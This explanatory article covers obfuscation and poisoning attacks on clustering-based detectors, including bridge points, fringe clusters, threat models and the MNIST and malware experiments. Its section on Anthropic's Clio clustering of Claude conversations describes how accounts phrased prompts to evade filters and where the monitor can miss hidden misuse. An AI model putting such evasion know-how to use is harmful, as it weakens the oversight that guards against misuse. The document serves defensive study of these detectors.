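# Obfuscation attacks on clustering-based detectors, and how they differ from poisoning

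## How clustering is used to detect malicious activity

Clustering groups unlabelled data so that similar items fall together. Security teams use it because most of the data they collect, such as network connections, new apps and new accounts, is not labelled as harmful or harmless, and because a new kind of attack has no past examples to match. A clustering-based detector flags an item as suspicious based on the cluster it joins or its distance from known clusters.

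Attackers have good reason to interfere with clustering. In an obfuscation attack, they alter malicious samples so that these join a chosen existing cluster, without changing how all other samples are grouped. In a poisoning attack, they add or alter data to change what a system learns; against clustering, the aim is usually to spoil the grouping of other samples. Biggio, Ariu and colleagues defined both attacks for clustering in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2013) and pointed out that the algorithms' designers had not planned for deliberate interference. In an evasion attack, which is closely related to obfuscation, an adversary alters an input so that an already trained model misjudges it.

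### Four ways to form clusters

Clustering requires each item to be represented as a list of numbers, called features. For malware that communicates over the web, Biggio and colleagues used six features: the numbers of requests that fetch data and that send data, and the average web address length, number of parameters per request, amount of data sent, and reply length. They rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1. For text and images, a trained model usually produces the list, called an embedding, and gives similar items embeddings that are close together.

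A single feature is enough to show how the methods work. Suppose an office has eight computers, and the detector's only data is the number of outside machines each one contacted in a minute, taken from the network log: 1, 2, 3, 5, 14, 15, 17 and 30. The four lowest numbers belong to desktops, the next three to mail and file servers, and the highest to an infected computer that is scanning for new victims.

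Single-linkage clustering starts with each computer in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, where the distance between two clusters is the distance between their closest members. In the office, the computers at 1, 2 and 3 merge at a distance of 1, and so do those at 14 and 15. At a distance of 2, the computer at 5 joins the desktops and the one at 17 joins the servers. The desktops and servers merge at 9, and the infected computer joins them at 13. The algorithm stores these merges as a tree, with each join drawn at the height of its distance. To get clusters, the analyst cuts the tree at some height and keeps together the computers that merged below the cut. A cut at 5 gives three clusters, one each for the desktops, the servers and the infected computer. A cut at 10 gives two, with the desktops and servers together and the infected computer still alone.

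The cut matters as much as the data, and real systems choose it by rule. In their malware experiment, Biggio and colleagues tried cuts that gave 2 to 25 clusters and kept the one with the best score for tight, well-separated groups, which gave about nine clusters. They studied single linkage because security systems had used it widely. Its weakness is that one close pair of points is enough to merge two groups, so a point placed between them can act as a bridge.

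Centroid methods describe each cluster by its centroid, the average position of its members. In k-means, the best known of them, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centroids, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. With k = 2 and centroids that start at 1 and 14, k-means splits the office data into the desktops, with a centroid around 2.75, and everything else, with a centroid around 19. The infected computer shares a cluster with the three servers and raises the centroid above all of them. A detector that checked only cluster membership would miss the infected computer, but one that measured distance would find it 11 away from the centroid, when the farthest server is 5 away. If the centroids start at 5 and 30 instead, the infected computer ends up alone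 and the other seven together. Biggio and colleagues say this dependence on the starting point makes it almost impossible to predict how k-means will respond to altered data.

Density methods group items that lie in crowded regions. DBSCAN, the common one, has two settings, a radius and a minimum count. An item is a core item if at least the minimum number of items, including itself, lie within its radius. DBSCAN builds each cluster by chaining together core items that are within the radius of one another, then adds any other items within the radius of a core item. The remaining items are noise. With a radius of 2 and a minimum of 3, the office yields a cluster of desktops, a cluster of servers and one noise point at 30. The analyst did not have to choose the number of clusters in advance.

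Graph methods use relations between items instead of positions. The analyst draws each computer as a node and links two computers when they contacted the same outside machines. A community is a set of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest. Two infected computers that receive commands from the same controller would be linked even if one was busy and the other nearly silent. *Tips for Adversarial Analytics*, by David Skillicorn, a computer scientist who works with police forces and government departments, argues that this kind of data is hard to manipulate. People choose their contacts one by one, he reasons, and someone who wants to look normal has no easy way to know how many contacts, or which ones, would produce a normal overall pattern.

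### What a detector does with the clusters

Detectors put clusters to work in three ways, and being hidden means something different in each.

Some detectors flag whatever lies far from the normal clusters. They assume that frequent means normal, which Skillicorn calls plausible for data in which adversaries are rare. To hide from such a detector, an item has to fall within the threshold distance of a normal cluster. If the infected office computer slows its scan from 30 contacts a minute to 19, both single linkage with the cut at 5 and DBSCAN group it with the servers. Under k-means, it lies 2.75 from the centroid of its cluster, only slightly farther than the server at 14, which lies 2.25 away. The attacker loses more than a third of the scanning speed by slowing down this much.

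Other detectors flag groups that act alike, treating the cluster itself as evidence. Analysts group malware samples into families by their web traffic, then generate signatures that detect each family's communications at the edge of a network. They also cluster records of domain-name lookups to find the domains that botnets, networks of hijacked computers, use to reach their controllers. AnDarwin, a tool for finding copied Android apps, runs DBSCAN with tight settings so that two apps in the same cluster are very probably copies. Crussell and Kegelmeyer explain in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit* that when a cluster contains apps from more than one developer, somebody has plagiarised.

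A detector of this kind can expose accounts that look ordinary individually, because a hundred accounts that are ordinary in the same way still form a cluster, which a reviewer may investigate. To avoid this, the attacker has to either spread the items out among different harmless neighbours or move them together into a harmless cluster so large and unremarkable that nobody inspects it. An attacker hiding a plagiarised app mainly needs to move it out of the cluster that contains the original.

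Clustering can help detect fake accounts. Anthropic, which develops the AI assistant Claude, built a system called Clio that groups users' conversations with Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Clio*: a model summarises some aspect of each conversation, such as the task; an embedding model turns the summary into numbers; k-means groups the numbers; and a model writes a title for each group. One large cluster contained requests from many different accounts for search-engine keywords about a single topic. No single conversation broke the rules, and the accounts had phrased their prompts carefully, apparently to evade the company's normal filters, as Platformer reported in *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*. Careful phrasing can defeat a filter that reads one conversation at a time or looks for repeated strings of text, but these prompts were still similar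 in meaning, so Clio grouped them together. Anthropic removed the accounts after an investigation.

These successes are not evidence of how many networks went unnoticed. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial behaviour could let harmful activity evade the system, and that the system is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Staff review the suspicious clusters. In *Clio* (2024), the post that introduced the system, Anthropic ruled out automatic enforcement based on a cluster at that time.

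The system is still in use and has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, at Oxford and at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. When a study finds clusters of misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team. The method has changed little. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), it still applies k-means to embedded summaries, and two runs on the same data will produce different clusterings. The appendix also states that each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about a tenth of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. A harmful request in a long, otherwise ordinary conversation could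 therefore end up in a cluster with an ordinary title.

A third kind of detector filters odd subgroups out of one class, usually to clean training data. An attacker may plant images of dogs, each with a small yellow square in the corner, under the label "cat", so that the trained model later calls anything with a yellow square a cat. The defender takes every training sample labelled "cat", records the internal activity each one produces in the model, and clusters the records. If the planted samples form a small cluster of their own, the defender deletes it. The filter does not use distance from normal data in general, since a dog is a normal image. The planted samples stay hidden if their records mix with those of the genuine cats. The filter also needs a class to search within. Mohus and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, a review of 86 papers, list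 activation clustering among the defences that do not suit generative models.

### Fringe clusters

Dutrisac and Skillicorn (2008), in *Hiding clusters in adversarial settings*, argued that the records of people with something to hide form small clusters on the fringes of normal ones, rather than single outliers or outlying clusters. Illicit activity makes these records somewhat unusual, but the effort to look normal makes them more like everyone else's. Dutrisac and Skillicorn concluded that many mainstream methods cannot detect such fringe clusters, naming methods that depend on distance and on convexity. These methods give each cluster a region without dents or hollows, so a small group just outside the normal records falls inside the normal cluster's region.

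Any cut low enough to separate a malicious cluster from a nearby normal one also separates harmless machines at the same distance. Suppose two infected computers in the office make 20 and 21 contacts a minute, and the nearest server is 3 away. With the cut at 5, single linkage merges them with the servers. Lowering the cut to 2.5 separates them and keeps the desktop and server clusters intact. But if a busy desktop reaches 8 contacts a minute, it is also 3 from its nearest neighbour, so the lower cut separates it too.

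The idea came out of work on escaping surveillance. In his 2007 master's thesis, *Counter-Surveillance in an Algorithmic World*, Dutrisac divided surveillance into collecting information, analysing it and acting on it. He found that earlier counter-measures had mostly addressed collection and action, and he developed ways to subvert the analysis, including cluster analysis. He wrote partly to protect privacy and civil liberties, so the person who hides in a cluster need not be a criminal. Biggio and colleagues later took up the fringe cluster as a technique in which an attacker deliberately places points close to the border of an existing cluster. By contrast, Dutrisac and Skillicorn's claim about where concealed records gather is an argument from motives, and it does not establish how close a given attacker can get.

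Skillicorn gives some reasons to think that adversaries often fail to imitate normal records closely enough. They may not know what normal looks like, and may overshoot: a person who feels obliged to have a social-media presence posts only bland material, and the blandness stands out. They also need to plan and work together, which leaves correlations between their records, so groups are easier to find than lone individuals. Hierarchical clustering can help, because a small adversary cluster may appear in the tree of merges as a branch that joins late. (In the office, the infected pair merges at a distance of 1 and joins the servers at 3, after the servers have merged among themselves.) But it takes too long for most large datasets, and the correlated records still tend to gather near the normal ones, where k-means and density methods put them in the larger group. *Adversarial Knowledge Discovery*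 (Skillicorn, 2009) argues that the analysis must keep adapting as both normal behavior and adversaries change.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability

Attackers differ in whether they can reach a fringe position, so any claim that a detector is safe or unsafe needs a description of the attacker. Biggio and colleagues adapted one for clustering from earlier work on models that learn from labelled data.

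An attacker's goal can be described by the harm it causes and by its scope. An integrity violation lets malicious activity pass while the system otherwise works normally. An availability violation makes the system's output too poor to use. In a privacy violation, the attacker works backwards from the clusters to learn about the people in the data. A targeted attack affects the grouping of particular samples, while an indiscriminate attack may affect any sample. In these terms, obfuscation is a targeted integrity violation, and poisoning is an indiscriminate availability violation.

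With labelled data, an attacker violates integrity by getting the model to classify a malicious sample as legitimate. Clustering has no legitimate class, so Biggio and colleagues define an integrity violation as changing how specific samples are grouped while limiting changes to the original clusters. This definition leaves out how the defender judges the cluster where the samples end up. A spam network that moves from one suspicious cluster to another meets the definition, even though the move doesn't help the attacker.

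The attacker's knowledge has four parts: the data, the features, the algorithm (including the rule for cutting a tree) and the algorithm's settings, such as its starting values. Few attackers can see the defender's data, but many can build a surrogate, a dataset or model that stands in for one they cannot see. For example, if a defender collects malware with honeypots, machines deliberately left open to infection, an attacker can run honeypots to collect malware from the same source. Mohus and Li found that an attacker's knowledge of the target greatly affects how well an attack performs. Experiments with perfect knowledge, where the attacker has all four parts, therefore show the worst case, and researchers can compare less informed attackers against it.

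The attacker's capability is limited by how many samples they can add and how far they can change each one. Adding samples is often easy. Crussell and Kegelmeyer observe that analysts frequently cluster "found data" of uncertain origin; anyone may have sent the messages in a large collection of email. The perturbation budget, $d_{\max}$, is the largest change the attacker may make to a sample, set so that the sample keeps its malicious function. Biggio and colleagues argue that clustering has no separate test phase, so the attacker can act only by manipulating the data to be clustered. This is true of a system that clusters each batch afresh, but a detector that forms its clusters once and compares later items with them does have a test phase, where the attacker can evade detection without changing the clusters.

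The three parts combine into one problem. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the attack samples before any alteration, and $\Omega(\mathcal{A})$ the collection of altered versions that the attacker's capability allows. Let $\theta$ stand for one possible state of the target (its data, algorithm and settings), and $\mu$ for the probabilities that the attacker gives to the different states. A function $g$ scores how close an altered set $\mathcal{A}'$ comes to the goal. The attacker then looks for

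$$\max_{\mathcal{A}' \in \Omega(\mathcal{A})} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\left[\, g(\mathcal{A}';\theta) \,\right],$$

the allowed alteration with the highest expected score. Under perfect knowledge $\mu$ puts all its weight on the true state, and the averaging disappears. For obfuscation, $g$ rewards closeness to the grouping that the attacker wants. Finding the exact maximum is hard for most algorithms, so attackers in practice use shortcuts fitted to the algorithm in front of them.

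Anthropic's analysis of its own conversation-clustering tool shows how much an attacker's limited knowledge and capability can matter. Anthropic considers an outsider who plants conversations to push another user's conversations into a cluster small enough to expose that user. The outsider would not know the researcher's question or the dates of the sample. The planted conversations would have to survive random sampling from a very large volume of traffic, cluster tightly enough to meet the minimum sizes, and pass automated and human review. Anthropic judges the attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. These obstacles do much less to stop a spammer who wants to avoid detection, because the spammer succeeds if their conversations are never sampled.

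### From feature values back to a working object

The model above lets the attacker choose feature values, but a real attacker has to send a program, a message or a stream of traffic, and the detector computes the features from it. Finding a real object whose features match the desired values is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. Sometimes no such object exists. With the six malware features, the calculated values might include 3.4 requests, or a long average reply for a program that sends no requests. In other cases, objects with the right features exist, but none of them does what the attacker needs. For example, a program that steals data can easily match the traffic of a harmless updater if it stops stealing data.

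The perturbation budget accounts for this second difficulty only roughly. It limits the distance between the old and new feature values, assuming that a small change preserves the malicious function. But some small changes break a program, while a large one, such as adding many requests to harmless sites, may not. The problem is harder with embeddings, because there is no simple rule for turning a chosen position back into a sentence that has that embedding and still makes the attacker's request.

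Biggio and colleagues regard the problem as common to all optimal attacks on learning systems, and expect each application to need its own solution. It was minor in their experiments, where changing a feature value corresponded directly to changing the sample. Images of handwritten digits are about the easiest case, because each feature is the brightness of one pixel, and any list of brightness values within the permitted range is an image that somebody could submit.

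## Handwritten digits hidden in the wrong cluster

Biggio and colleagues tested obfuscation on images of handwritten digits. Their attacker has 100 images of the digit 3 and wants them grouped with the 6s, while the 0s, 1s and 6s stay grouped as before. The 3s represent malware or spam, and their resemblance to a 3 represents the malicious function the attacker has to preserve.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

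Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the defender's original data, $f$ the clustering algorithm, and $\mathcal{C} = f(\mathcal{D})$ the clustering it produces without an attack. The attacker changes the samples $\mathcal{A}$ into $\mathcal{A}'$, and the algorithm runs on $\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{A}'$.

The attacker begins by writing down a target clustering, $\mathcal{C}^t$, which states for every sample which others it should end up with. On the original data the target must agree with $\mathcal{C}$. In symbols, $\pi_{\mathcal{D}}(\mathcal{C}^t) = \mathcal{C}$, where $\pi_{\mathcal{D}}$ means "look only at the samples in $\mathcal{D}$". The attacker is free to choose where the altered samples go. The attack is then the solution of

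$$\min_{\mathcal{A}'} \; d_c\big(\mathcal{C}^t, f(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{A}')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_s(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{A}') \le d_{\max}.$$

Here $d_c$ is the distance between two clusterings, and $d_s$ measures how much the attacker has changed the samples. For the digits, Biggio and colleagues used

$$d_s(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{A}') = \max_i \lVert a_i - a_i' \rVert_2,$$

the straight-line distance between a sample $a_i$ and its altered version $a_i'$, taken for the sample that changed most. Each sample therefore has the whole budget $d_{\max}$ to itself, and a large change to one image leaves no less for the others.

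The requirement to leave other samples alone applies to the target and not to the outcome. An alteration that disturbs the original clusters breaks no rule; it only scores worse, by an amount that depends on $d_c$. (The same paper's poisoning attack uses $d_c$ the other way round, and maximises the distance from the original clustering.)

### The distance between two clusterings

Cluster names carry no information, since one run may label the 6s cluster 1 and the next run may label them cluster 3. The number of clusters can also differ between runs. Biggio and colleagues therefore compare pairs of samples. They record a clustering of $n$ samples into $k$ clusters as a matrix $Y$ with $n$ rows and $k$ columns, which has a 1 where a sample belongs to a cluster and a 0 elsewhere. The product $YY^\top$ then has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, with a 1 wherever two samples share a cluster. The distance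 is

$$d_c(Y, Y') = \lVert YY^\top - Y'Y'^\top \rVert_F.$$

The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Each entry of the difference is 0, 1 or −1, and each pair of samples appears twice, once in each order. The squared distance is therefore twice the number of pairs that are together in one clustering and apart in the other. The formula also works when $Y$ holds probabilities of membership, for algorithms that give them.

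*Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study* (Zheng and Li, 2025) gives a small example of how the count behaves. Five points form two clusters, one with four points and one with a single point. Moving one point from the large cluster to the small one separates it from three points and joins it to one. Four pairs change, so the squared distance is 8. Moving two points changes six pairs and gives 12. Moving three also gives 12, although the clustering has changed more. In general, moving $s$ of $n$ points between two clusters gives $2s(n-s)$, which grows only until $s$ reaches half of $n$.

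Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019) later adopted the measure for an attack on two clusters in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, and wrote that it increases with the number of points that move from one cluster to the other. Zheng and Li show that this is true only up to the halfway point, and they warn that a badly chosen measure can be misleading about an attack's effect.

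This problem does not arise in the digit experiment. The target cluster contains 330 6s and 100 3s, 430 images in total. If $r$ of the 3s are still in a cluster of their own, the number of wrong pairs is $r(430 - r)$. That is 33,000 when all the 3s are outside, 19,000 when half are, 4,200 when ten are, and zero when the attack has fully succeeded. Since $r$ never exceeds 100, the score improves with every 3 that joins the 6s.

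Because the attack measures disturbance to other clusters by counting wrong pairs, it penalizes damage to large clusters far more than damage to small ones. Suppose the attacker hides all the 3s but also causes the 0s to merge with the 6s. That merger creates 330 × 430 = 141,900 wrong pairs, over four times as many as if the attacker had done nothing. Merging a harmless cluster of ten samples into the 6s would create only 4,300. This difference could matter in a security system where the small clusters are the interesting ones.

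### Moving each sample towards its nearest target

The attacker cannot feasibly find an exact solution for the digits, because that would mean choosing 78,400 numbers (100 images of 784 pixels each) and scoring each candidate by rerunning the clustering. Biggio and colleagues note that random search would need a very large number of runs, so they use a shortcut designed for single linkage.

For each attack sample $a_i$, the attacker finds $d_i$, the closest original sample in the target cluster, and moves straight towards it:

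$$a_i' = a_i + \alpha\,(d_i - a_i), \qquad \alpha = \min\!\left(1, \frac{d_{\max}}{\lVert d_i - a_i \rVert_2}\right).$$

If the nearest 6 is at a distance of 5 and the budget is 2, $\alpha$ is 0.4 and the image moves two fifths of the way to that 6. Each pixel takes 60% of its brightness from the 3 and 40% from the 6. With a budget of 5 or more, $\alpha$ is 1 and the image becomes an exact copy of a real 6.

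The nearest member of a cluster tends to lie on the side facing the attacker, so the shortcut moves samples towards the edge of the 6s rather than their centre. Dutrisac and Skillicorn described this fringe position. The shortcut also doesn't use the clustering algorithm. It moves each sample towards the nearest 6 until the sample reaches it or the budget runs out.

### The experiment

Biggio and colleagues used greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, and rescaled pixel brightness to run from 0 to 1. For each digit, they kept the 700 images closest to that digit's average image, so that each digit would form one cluster at the start. In each of five runs, they drew 330 images each of 0, 1 and 6 at random from these sets, along with 100 images of 3. They gave the attacker perfect knowledge and averaged the results over the five runs.

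They also gave the defender a very good rule for choosing where to cut the tree of merges. Let $\mathcal{C}^\star = f(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{A})$ be the clustering of the data with the 3s unaltered. At each budget, the defender chose the cut that brought the result closest to $\mathcal{C}^\star$, which kept the 3s and 6s as separate as any cut could.

With small budgets the attack failed, and the four digits formed four clusters. As the budget rose, the cluster of 3s broke up, typically into two or three pieces, because the cuts that separated some 3s from the 6s also separated 3s from each other. At budgets of about 3 to 4, only three clusters remained. The average distance from the attacker's target was almost zero, so nearly all the 3s had joined the 6s and the other digits were undisturbed. Above 4, the attack became less effective. The number of clusters returned to four, and some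 of the altered 3s separated from the 6s.

Distances of 3 and 4 are modest, since the largest possible distance between two images is 28. Turning nine pixels from fully black to fully white moves an image by 3, and turning sixteen moves it by 4. If the change is spread evenly over all 784 pixels, each pixel changes by 0.11 for a distance of 3 and 0.14 for a distance of 4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

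Biggio and colleagues show one handwritten 3 at several budgets and judge that it still clearly resembles a 3 when the budget is between 2 and 4. They compared only one image, by eye, but the result supports their main point that the attack can succeed while the sample is still recognizable. The result does not carry over directly to malware, where small changes can break a program.

### Why a larger change can hide fewer samples

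The attacker did worse at larger budgets, despite having more freedom. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to the loss of a bridge between the two digits. At budgets of 3 to 4, some of the altered 3s lay between the digits and connected the remaining 3s to the 6s. At larger budgets, these images had moved too close to the 6s to connect the two groups.

A one-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Several attack samples lie at 0. The target cluster is centred on 8, and its nearest member is at 5. The defender uses single linkage and cuts the tree at 2.6, so two groups merge if their closest members are at most 2.6 apart. The attacker moves one sample towards the target and leaves the others at 0.

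| Distance moved | Distance to the other attack samples | Distance to the nearest target sample | Single linkage, cut at 2.6 | k-means, centroids held at 0 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Stays with the attack samples | Stays with the attack samples |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Becomes a bridge and merges everything | Stays with the attack samples |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Joins the target cluster alone | Stays with the attack samples |

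The move of 2.5 hides every attack sample, including those the attacker never touched, while the longer move of 3 hides only one. A bridge has to be within 2.6 of both groups, so only a move of between 2.4 and 2.6 creates one. If the gap between the groups were more than 5.2, the attacker would need a chain of samples to connect them.

A lower cut, at 2.4, would leave the moved sample in a cluster by itself and keep the two groups apart. But a lower cut can also split harmless clusters, as with the office computers. The defender in the experiment faced the same trade-off. Biggio and colleagues let the defender choose the cut whose clusters best matched $\mathcal{C}^\star$, so where that cut put the 3s with the 6s, no other cut matched more closely.

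The line simplifies how the attack samples move in the experiment. If all the attack samples on the line moved a distance of 3, they would stay together, 2 from the target, and all of them would join it. The reversal happens only if some samples fall behind others. In the experiment, every image of a 3 moved towards its own nearest 6, so gaps could open between images that had started close together. Biggio and colleagues do not report how many images acted as bridges.

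The reversal offers a defender little protection, because it comes from the shortcut, not the problem itself. A budget of 5 permits every alteration that a budget of 3.5 permits, so the best possible score cannot get worse as the budget grows. The shortcut does worse with the larger budget because it always uses all of it. An attacker with perfect knowledge could try several distances and keep the best, but one who did not know the cut would have trouble telling where to stop. With a large enough budget, the shortcut turns each 3 into a copy of a 6. The copy shares a cluster with that 6 at any cut, but it is no longer an image of a 3.

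Biggio and colleagues suggest that a smarter attacker could alter only a very small share of the samples to serve as bridges and leave the rest unchanged. The unaltered samples would keep their full malicious function, and the perturbation budget would apply only to the few that the attacker might be willing to sacrifice. The researchers left testing this idea to future work.

Such an attack would work against a detector that uses only a sample's cluster assignment. On the line, the untouched samples at 0 would share a cluster with the target samples but still be 5 from the nearest of them and 8 from their centre. A detector that measured distance from the target cluster's original centroid would get the same result for them as before the attack.

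### What changes with another algorithm

The last column of the table shows the same moves against k-means. The centroids stay at 0 and 8, as they would in a detector that formed its clusters once and compares later samples with them. The boundary is halfway between them, at 4, so a sample moved by 3 is still closer to its own centroid, at a distance of 3, than to the target's, at a distance of 5. The attacker has to move a sample by more than 4 to hide it, and hiding one doesn't help hide the others, because k-means assigns each sample separately.

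If the defender reran k-means with the altered sample included, the centroids would shift slightly. For example, if the attacker moved one of ten attack samples to 3, the first centroid would move to 0.3 and the boundary to 4.15, so the attacker would have to move the sample a little farther to cross it.

This fits Biggio and colleagues' expectation that methods based on averages or density may resist poisoning better than single linkage does, but may not resist obfuscation. Averaging removes the weakness that bridges exploit, but a sample that crosses the boundary is still in the wrong cluster. Biggio and colleagues caution that their results do not generalise directly to other algorithms.

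Zheng and Li can identify in advance some changes to the data that will not affect the grouping in convex clustering, a method based on averages. Convex clustering gives every point its own centroid, and balances keeping each centroid near its point against pulling the centroids together. Points whose centroids end up in the same place form a cluster. In their example, four points at 0, 2, 10 and 14 form two pairs. The point at 10 can move anywhere between 8.8 and about 22.7 with a guarantee that the grouping will stay the same, provided the analyst sets the strength of the pull to suit the altered data. Outside that range, the grouping may or may not change. If the point moves to −4, for example, it joins the pair at 0 and 2.

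Zheng and Li also consider the reverse problem of finding the smallest change that produces a given effect. This is closer to the problem faced by someone hiding malware, since every unnecessary change puts the program at risk. They consider this version harder to solve because the set of changes large enough to produce the effect has no explicit description. Biggio and colleagues got an approximate answer for the digits by trying a range of budgets. With their shortcut, the smallest sufficient budget was about 3.

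### Limits of the experiment

A real attacker might need more or less than that figure of about 3, because two of the assumptions behind it have opposite effects. The attacker is helped by having perfect knowledge, which lets them see every 6 in the defender's data and pick the nearest. The cut rule helps the defender, but it relies on $\mathcal{C}^\star$, which a defender would never have in practice because it requires knowing what the attack samples looked like before the attacker altered them. Biggio and colleagues chose this rule to show the least damage the attack could do. An ordinary rule, such as the score for tight, well-separated groups in their malware experiment, might have let the 3s merge with the 6s sooner.

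The data were also unusually tidy, because Biggio and colleagues kept only the images closest to each digit's average. Messier data could make obfuscation easier or harder. Clusters that lie closer together need shorter moves and are easier to bridge, but attack samples that start out scattered do not form one group that a single bridge can connect to another cluster. The paper tests poisoning on both malware and digits, but obfuscation only on digits.

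In *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020) note that researchers later extended the work to complete linkage, which measures the distance between two clusters by their farthest members. They add that these early attacks all assumed that the attacker knew the algorithm perfectly, while their own attack and that of Chhabra and colleagues do not.

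Chhabra and colleagues also object that the earlier attacks did nothing to stop an altered sample from standing out as an outlier. The optimisation problem does not penalise positions in empty space, and a bridge has to occupy one. On the line, the bridge at 2.5 is at least 2.5 from any other point, so a defender who discarded isolated points before clustering could remove it and separate the two groups again.

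## Damaging the clusters instead: poisoning attacks and how they differ

An attacker who has nothing to hide and only wants to spoil the defender's analysis can also use a bridge, placing a few points between two clusters that contain none of the attacker's samples so that the algorithm merges them. Biggio and colleagues call this poisoning and describe it in the same notation as the attack on the digits.

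### The poisoning problem

The attacker adds a set of samples $\mathcal{A}'$ to the original data $\mathcal{D}$, and the defender clusters everything together. Let $f_{\mathcal{D}}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{A}')$ be the result with the attack samples left out, so that it covers only the original data. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{\mathcal{A}'} \; d_c\big(\mathcal{C}, f_{\mathcal{D}}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{A}')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\mathcal{A}'| \le m, \quad x_{\text{lb}} \le a_i' \le x_{\text{ub}}.$$

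As before, $\mathcal{C}$ is the clustering without an attack, and $d_c$ counts the pairs of samples that are together in one clustering and apart in the other. The attacker can add at most $m$ samples. The lower and upper bounds keep each feature within a fixed range, such as its range in the original data.

Unlike obfuscation, poisoning has no target clustering, so any change to how the original samples are grouped counts as damage. There is also no perturbation budget $d_{\max}$, because the attacker has no existing samples to alter. They can create new samples from scratch, and these only need to disturb the clusters. The damage score ignores how the algorithm groups the attack samples, because the attacker gains nothing from their grouping and including it could distort the score.

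### How a bridge damages clusters

In the earlier example of eight office computers, the desktops contact 1, 2, 3 and 5 outside machines a minute, the servers 14, 15 and 17, and the infected computer 30. Single linkage with a cut at 5 puts each group in its own cluster. The attacker then plugs in two extra machines and sets them to contact 8 and 11 outside machines a minute. The gaps from 5 to 8, 8 to 11 and 11 to 14 are all 3, which is below the cut, so the desktops and servers merge into one cluster.

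A defender who notices can lower the cut to 2.5, which separates the two groups again. Each group stays whole because no desktop or server is more than 2 from its nearest neighbour. But suppose the attacker plugs in four machines instead, at 7, 9, 11 and 13. The gaps along the bridge are now no wider than the widest gaps inside the groups. Any cut above 2 merges the desktops with the servers, which wrongly joins 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of computers. A cut between 1 and 2 keeps the groups apart but also splits off the desktop at 5 and the server at 17, which separates five pairs that belong together. A cut below 1 isolates every computer and separates nine such pairs. The defender's best choice is therefore a cut between 1 and 2, which leaves the original eight computers in five clusters instead of three.

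A bridge can therefore cause clusters to merge if the defender leaves the cut where it was, or to break up if the defender lowers the cut to undo the merger.

An attacker can find good positions for bridges with little work. When the defender cuts the tree into $k$ clusters, the cut removes $k-1$ links, each of which joins the two closest members of neighbouring groups. In the attack by Biggio and colleagues, the attacker considers only the midpoints of these links, adds the most damaging one, and repeats the process with the new clusters. Testing each midpoint by rerunning the clustering is accurate but slow. A faster version assumes that each midpoint would merge the clusters on either side and calculates the resulting damage. Another fast version replaces firm cluster assignments with estimated probabilities. This helps the attacker plan ahead, because a single point in a wide gap between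 two large clusters may have no effect until later points complete the connection.

### Poisoned malware and poisoned digits

Biggio and colleagues tested these attacks with an attacker who had perfect knowledge. They again gave the defender the cut closest to the original clustering, so the damage they measured is the least these attack samples could have caused.

The malware experiment used 475 samples, drawn at random in each of five runs from 1,000 collected in March 2010. The six features of web traffic came from an existing malware-clustering system. The attacker injected up to 25 samples, or 5% of the data. At that point the roughly nine original clusters had become 20 to 25, and the two faster attacks had split each original cluster into 2.4 to 2.8 pieces on average. The paper gives the starting number as three in one place, but nine clusters split into that many pieces make 22 to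 25, which matches the total. The version of the attack that planned ahead did best as the injected share approached 5%.

The number of clusters is not a reliable measure of the damage. When Biggio and colleagues injected samples at random positions, the number of clusters also rose steadily, but only because each sample formed its own cluster. The grouping of the real malware did not change. A defender who watched only the count could mistake this for a successful attack.

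The digit clusters were far more fragile. The data consisted of 330 images each of 0, 1 and 6, and injecting just two images, about 0.2% of the total, raised the number of clusters to 100. This was the maximum the experiment allowed, so the true effect may have been larger. After ten injected images, each digit was split across about 34 clusters. The first attack images looked like blends of two digits, a 0 with a 6 or a 1 with a 6. Random images again had no effect.

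Biggio and colleagues conclude that having many features, 784 in this case, protects against careless attacks, because a random point will almost certainly land far from everything else. It also makes a carefully placed point much more harmful. They do not explain why, but the office example suggests a reason. To undo a bridge at the midpoint between two digits, the defender has to cut below half the distance between them. Images with hundreds of features rarely have neighbours that close, even among images of the same digit, so the lower cut also splits images of the same digit into separate clusters.

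Hardly any of the pieces contained images of more than one digit, so an analyst who looked at each cluster could still name its contents correctly. This would take longer, because there would be 100 clusters to look at instead of three. The attack would do more harm to an automatic system that wrote one signature per cluster, since each signature would be based on a small part of a family.

These figures can be compared directly with those for hiding, because Biggio and colleagues used the same digits, the same algorithm and a similarly generous cut for both. The attacker altered 100 images, each by a distance of about 3, to hide the 3s, but added only two images to wreck the clustering.

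### Malheur: bridges built from real malware

The web-traffic experiment used a simplified system and let the attacker choose feature values freely. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2014), Biggio, Rieck and colleagues attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that analysts had used on malware found in the wild. They required every injected sample to correspond to a working program.

Malheur starts from a log of the requests each program makes to the operating system while running in a sandbox, a closed environment. It turns the log into a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each type of event that occurred. It then scales the list to a vector of length 1, which makes programs with many types of event comparable to those with few. The lists covered 85 types of event for an older collection of 3,131 samples and 78 for a newer one of 657 samples from five malware families.

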